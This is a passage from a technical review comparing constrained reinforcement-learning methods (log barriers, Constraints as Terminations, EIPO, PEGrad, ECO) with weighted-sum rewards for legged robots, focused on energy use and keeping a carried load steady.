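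A threshold of zero would forbid every breach, but Kim and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve when the policy's commands are partly random. They let most types of undesirable event occur in up to 2.5 per cent of steps. Their policy runs 100 times a second, which permits two or three breaches each second. Even slight breaches at that rate could make the box creep about 2 cm a minute. A breach also counts the same whatever its size, so a policy could use up its allowance on one violent landing. A designer might therefore set two thresholds, a loose one for slight breaches and a very strict one for large ones.

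Both kinds of limit also average over all the simulated robots, so a policy can treat the load roughly on stairs and still stay within the limits if it is gentle enough on flat ground.

Kim and colleagues' framework has three reward terms (speed tracking, torque and smooth commands) and eleven constraints. They trained six kinds of quadruped and a humanoid in simulation, then ran two of the quadrupeds outdoors. One constraint limits trunk motion by keeping the average of the absolute vertical speed, roll rate and pitch rate below 0.35, which mixes metres and radians.

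They enforce the limits with a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. For each constraint, the barrier adds log(d − C) ÷ t to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the constrained quantity C approaches its limit d. An untrained policy starts outside some limits, where the logarithm is undefined, so the program first relaxes each limit to just above the current value of C, then tightens it as the policy improves. The table shows the trunk motion of their main robot, Raibo, after training with different settings.

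| Change to the training | Trunk motion (limit 0.35) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Torque weight doubled | 0.33 |
| Weight on smooth commands doubled | 0.32 |
| Barrier that acts further from the limit (t = 10) | 0.24 |
| Barrier that acts only near the limit (t = 1,000) | 0.45 |
| Limit relaxed by larger amounts | 0.44 |

The second row matters most for a load because it shows that with a limit, doubling the torque weight left trunk motion almost unchanged, whereas in the weighted sum, doubling the energy weight doubled the trunk penalty needed to prevent a bounce. The last two rows show that poor settings can still let the policy settle well above the limit.

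However, the limit itself would do little to protect a parcel. Kim and colleagues chose it from values logged during training, not from what any load can withstand. The invented bounce scores about 0.6 and would fail because it pitches. A perfectly level pronk could leave the ground at 2.1 m/s, rise 22 cm, and still pass. Their framework rules out a pronk through another constraint, which compares the feet with a clock set to a trot. When they reset the clock for a bound and kept the other parameters, the robot learned to bound, in simulation and on real hardware. They do not report the bound's trunk motion, so it's unclear whether the bound met the limit.

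They checked joint angles, speeds and torques on the real Raibo over about 25 minutes outdoors. At most 0.7 per cent of the data breached the limits, below the permitted 2.5 per cent. They did not check trunk motion this way.

### Making a breach reduce all future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, whose title stands for Constraints as Terminations, extend the usual rule that a fall ends the attempt and forfeits all later rewards. In CaT, a breach at any time step causes a partial loss of the same kind. The program computes

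δ = p × (size of the breach ÷ largest recent breach)

and multiplies that step's reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. The simulation itself carries on, so the policy can learn to recover.

The loss from a breach depends on all the reward the robot would still have earned. Suppose each step earns 1, and a robot with no breaches has a discounted return of 100. A bouncing robot breaks the acceleration limit once in every stride of 25 steps, as badly as any robot in the recent data. With p = 0.25, its return drops to about 53. Bouncing would have to nearly double the reward per step to make up for that, and saving 10 watts adds far less. Load safety can still be traded for energy in principle, but few energy savings would be large enough.

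Chane-Sane and colleagues call most limits soft and raise their p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At 0.05 the bouncing robot would keep a return of about 85, so the policy can explore movements that break the limits before the penalty becomes severe. Hard limits, with p = 1, cover knee and trunk collisions and the force on each foot.

They compared CaT with other methods on flat simulated ground, using the small quadruped Solo-12 and more than 60 limits. CaT's policy exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for an established method that adds a penalty while a limit is broken. It also earned more reward (683 compared with 593). The policy earned no reward when they made every limit hard, or when they ended the reward at the first breach of any limit.

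CaT suits a peak limit on a load because it acts at every step and takes away more future reward for larger breaches. It needs rewards that are never negative, because otherwise losing future rewards would be a benefit, as it is for the robot that learns to fall. Chane-Sane and colleagues limit the trunk's tilt only on flat ground, to give the policy more freedom on obstacles. A designer copying their set-up for a loose box would have to apply that limit on slopes too, where the box needs it most.

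### Putting speed before energy

Other researchers keep energy out of the weighted sum by ranking it below the task. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, apply a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which solves

minimise energy use, subject to task return = the highest task return possible

Nobody knows the highest possible return in advance, so the program trains a second policy on the task alone and uses its return as the target. The main policy maximises α × task return − energy. Whenever the main policy does worse on the task than the second policy, α increases, so α serves as the multiplier.

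In a test where a simulated Unitree Go1 had to run as fast as it could, the EIPO policy reached 2.86 m/s. Ordinary PPO reached 2.12 m/s without an energy term and 1.37 to 1.64 m/s with one, across the eight weights tested. On the real robot, EIPO reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating when the run ended. An extra objective can't raise the best possible task return, so plain PPO had evidently failed to find the fastest gait. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that adapting the weight during training helped. The comparison therefore measures better learning as well as the effect of the ranking.

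For a load, the gait matters more than the speed. The team also trained an EIPO policy to follow speed commands, using only speed tracking and energy as reward terms. On the real robot, it walked at low speeds and galloped with a flight phase at its top speed. The method worked as intended, since saving energy did not interfere with speed. But the task reward had no term for a load, so nothing in the ranking protected one.

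*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* reaches a similar ranking with a single policy. Its method, PEGrad, works on gradients, the directions in which to change the network's parameters to improve each objective. If g_R is the gradient for the task and g_E the one for energy, PEGrad replaces g_E with

g_E − [(g_R · g_E) ÷ (g_R · g_R)] × g_R

This removes the component of g_E along g_R. The remainder is perpendicular to the task gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the task return. The program also shrinks the remainder if it is longer than g_R.

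For example, suppose a network has only two parameters, and moving them in the direction (1, 0) improves speed, (−1, 1) saves energy and (0, −1) steadies the load.

- If the task is speed alone, PEGrad turns the energy direction into (0, 1). Speed is safe, but the step moves the load in exactly the wrong direction.
- If the task is speed plus load, its direction is (1, −1), the exact opposite of the energy direction. PEGrad removes the whole energy step.

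Over ten simulated tasks, *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* reports 64 per cent less energy use, measured as the sum of the motor torques, than training without an energy term, at similar task performance. On a real Go2 walking at 0.5 m/s, a policy trained with PEGrad, the paper's method, drew 20 per cent less current and needed 16 per cent less torque than one trained with the best hand-tuned torque weight. The policy trained with no torque penalty made large jumps and could not finish the course, so this is another case in which an energy term made the gait gentler.

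In the same project's successful tests on the Go2, a style reward encouraged the robot to imitate recordings of the manufacturer's controller. With other reward designs, the simulated robot saved torque in stranger ways. One policy raised its trunk as high as it could and took short, rapid steps, and another dragged two of its legs. When the researchers added a term favouring left-right symmetry, the robot hopped. Their published reward for the Go2 includes the usual penalties on vertical speed, rocking and tilt as ordinary weighted terms. PEGrad protects the total of the task terms rather than each one, so better speed tracking can still make up for more bobbing.

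The researchers suggest applying the method repeatedly to rank each objective in order, but leave this to future work. Load steadiness could not go first in that order, because the load is steadiest when the robot stands still. If speed came second, the robot could only choose among ways of standing still. A limit avoids this problem because the load only has to be steady enough.

### When energy is the limit

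ECO reverses the roles again by taking energy out of the reward and setting a maximum for it. The robot, BRUCE, is a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. At 0.1 m/s, it may use 60 joules in a 24-second attempt, an average of 2.5 watts. Huang and colleagues first trained it with ordinary PPO, and it used about 100 joules. They then tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose the one that best balanced energy use and stable walking. A second limit keeps the left and right legs' movements symmetrical.

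On the real robot, at about 0.12 m/s, ECO used 1.75 watts, PPO with an energy penalty used 3.91, and a model-predictive controller used 9.12. The team had tried penalty weights across several orders of magnitude, but low weights saved little energy and high weights made the robot fall. BRUCE's trunk also bobbed less under ECO than under the other two controllers, though the published curves come from single runs. The robot was walking slowly, and at low speeds saving energy and keeping the trunk level tend to go together.

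At higher speeds, an energy limit could help or harm a load, depending on how tight it is. In the invented example, the trot uses 60 watts and the bounce 50. With a limit of 70, both gaits pass and saving 10 watts adds nothing to the score, so even a small trunk penalty makes the trot score higher. With a limit of 55, only the trot uses too much energy. The multiplier on energy then rises past 0.06 per watt, where it outweighs the usual trunk penalties, and the robot has to bounce at least half the time to keep its average within the limit. A designer who tightens an energy limit until training starts to fail, and checks only for stable walking, could end up with the bounce, which throws off the parcel.

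For a delivery robot, it makes more sense to limit the load's disturbance and leave energy in the reward. None of these five studies limited the motion of a load. Their limits cover energy, motors, feet and trunk motion.

### The case for plain weights

A set of limits may be impossible for any policy to satisfy, whereas a weighted sum always has a best policy. Suppose a robot cannot walk on stairs without exceeding its load limit by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.01 at every update. After 1,500 updates it reaches 15, and the penalty is then at least 1.5 per step higher for walking than for standing still. That is as much as Affonso and colleagues' robot earns for following its forward speed command perfectly, so the robot stops. A barrier that relaxes the limit to suit the current policy may avoid this, but the trained policy then exceeds the original limit, and the designer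 finds out only by measuring.

More limits also make training harder. When the ECO team added limits on foot height, foot slip and self-collision, the simulated BRUCE fell much sooner, and no method they tried met the self-collision limit. They suspect that a humanoid, which balances on two small feet, has less room to satisfy many limits than a quadruped. Kim and colleagues' quadrupeds worked with eleven limits, and Chane-Sane and colleagues' worked with more than 60.

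There is no agreement on the best algorithm either, and each team's own choice did best on its own robot. Kim and colleagues' barrier did better than a method that adds a penalty only while a limit is broken. Chane-Sane and colleagues found that CaT did better than a variant of that method. In ECO's tests, the self-adjusting multiplier did better than both the penalty method and a barrier.

Constrained methods also need extra training components or code. EIPO trains a second policy. PEGrad trains a second critic and computes two gradients, which increased training time from 7.6 to 8.4 hours on one computer. CaT needs the least, only a few extra lines of code.

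For one robot with one fixed task, the multiplier settles near a value that the designer could have found by trial and error. Kim and colleagues give an idea of how much work this saves. They started with a two-term reward and wanted a trot without foot slip or body contact. Tuning weights took nine rounds of training, in which they often multiplied a weight by 100 to see any effect. Setting limits took three rounds. This illustrates the practical advantage of a limit such as 0.1 m/s on foot slip, which has an obvious meaning that a weight of 1,000 lacks. However, Kim and colleagues favour constraints, and this was a demonstration, not a controlled trial.

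A designer can get part of that benefit from an ordinary weighted term that applies only above a threshold:

penalty = w × max(0, horizontal acceleration − 2.7)²

ECO's reward contains a similar term, which penalizes foot forces only above 50 newtons. For a load, friction would determine the threshold, and gentle motion would not be penalized. PPO can train with this penalty without changes to the algorithm. A large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty, so the designer would have to choose the weight w based on the largest plausible saving, then measure how often the trained robot exceeds the threshold.
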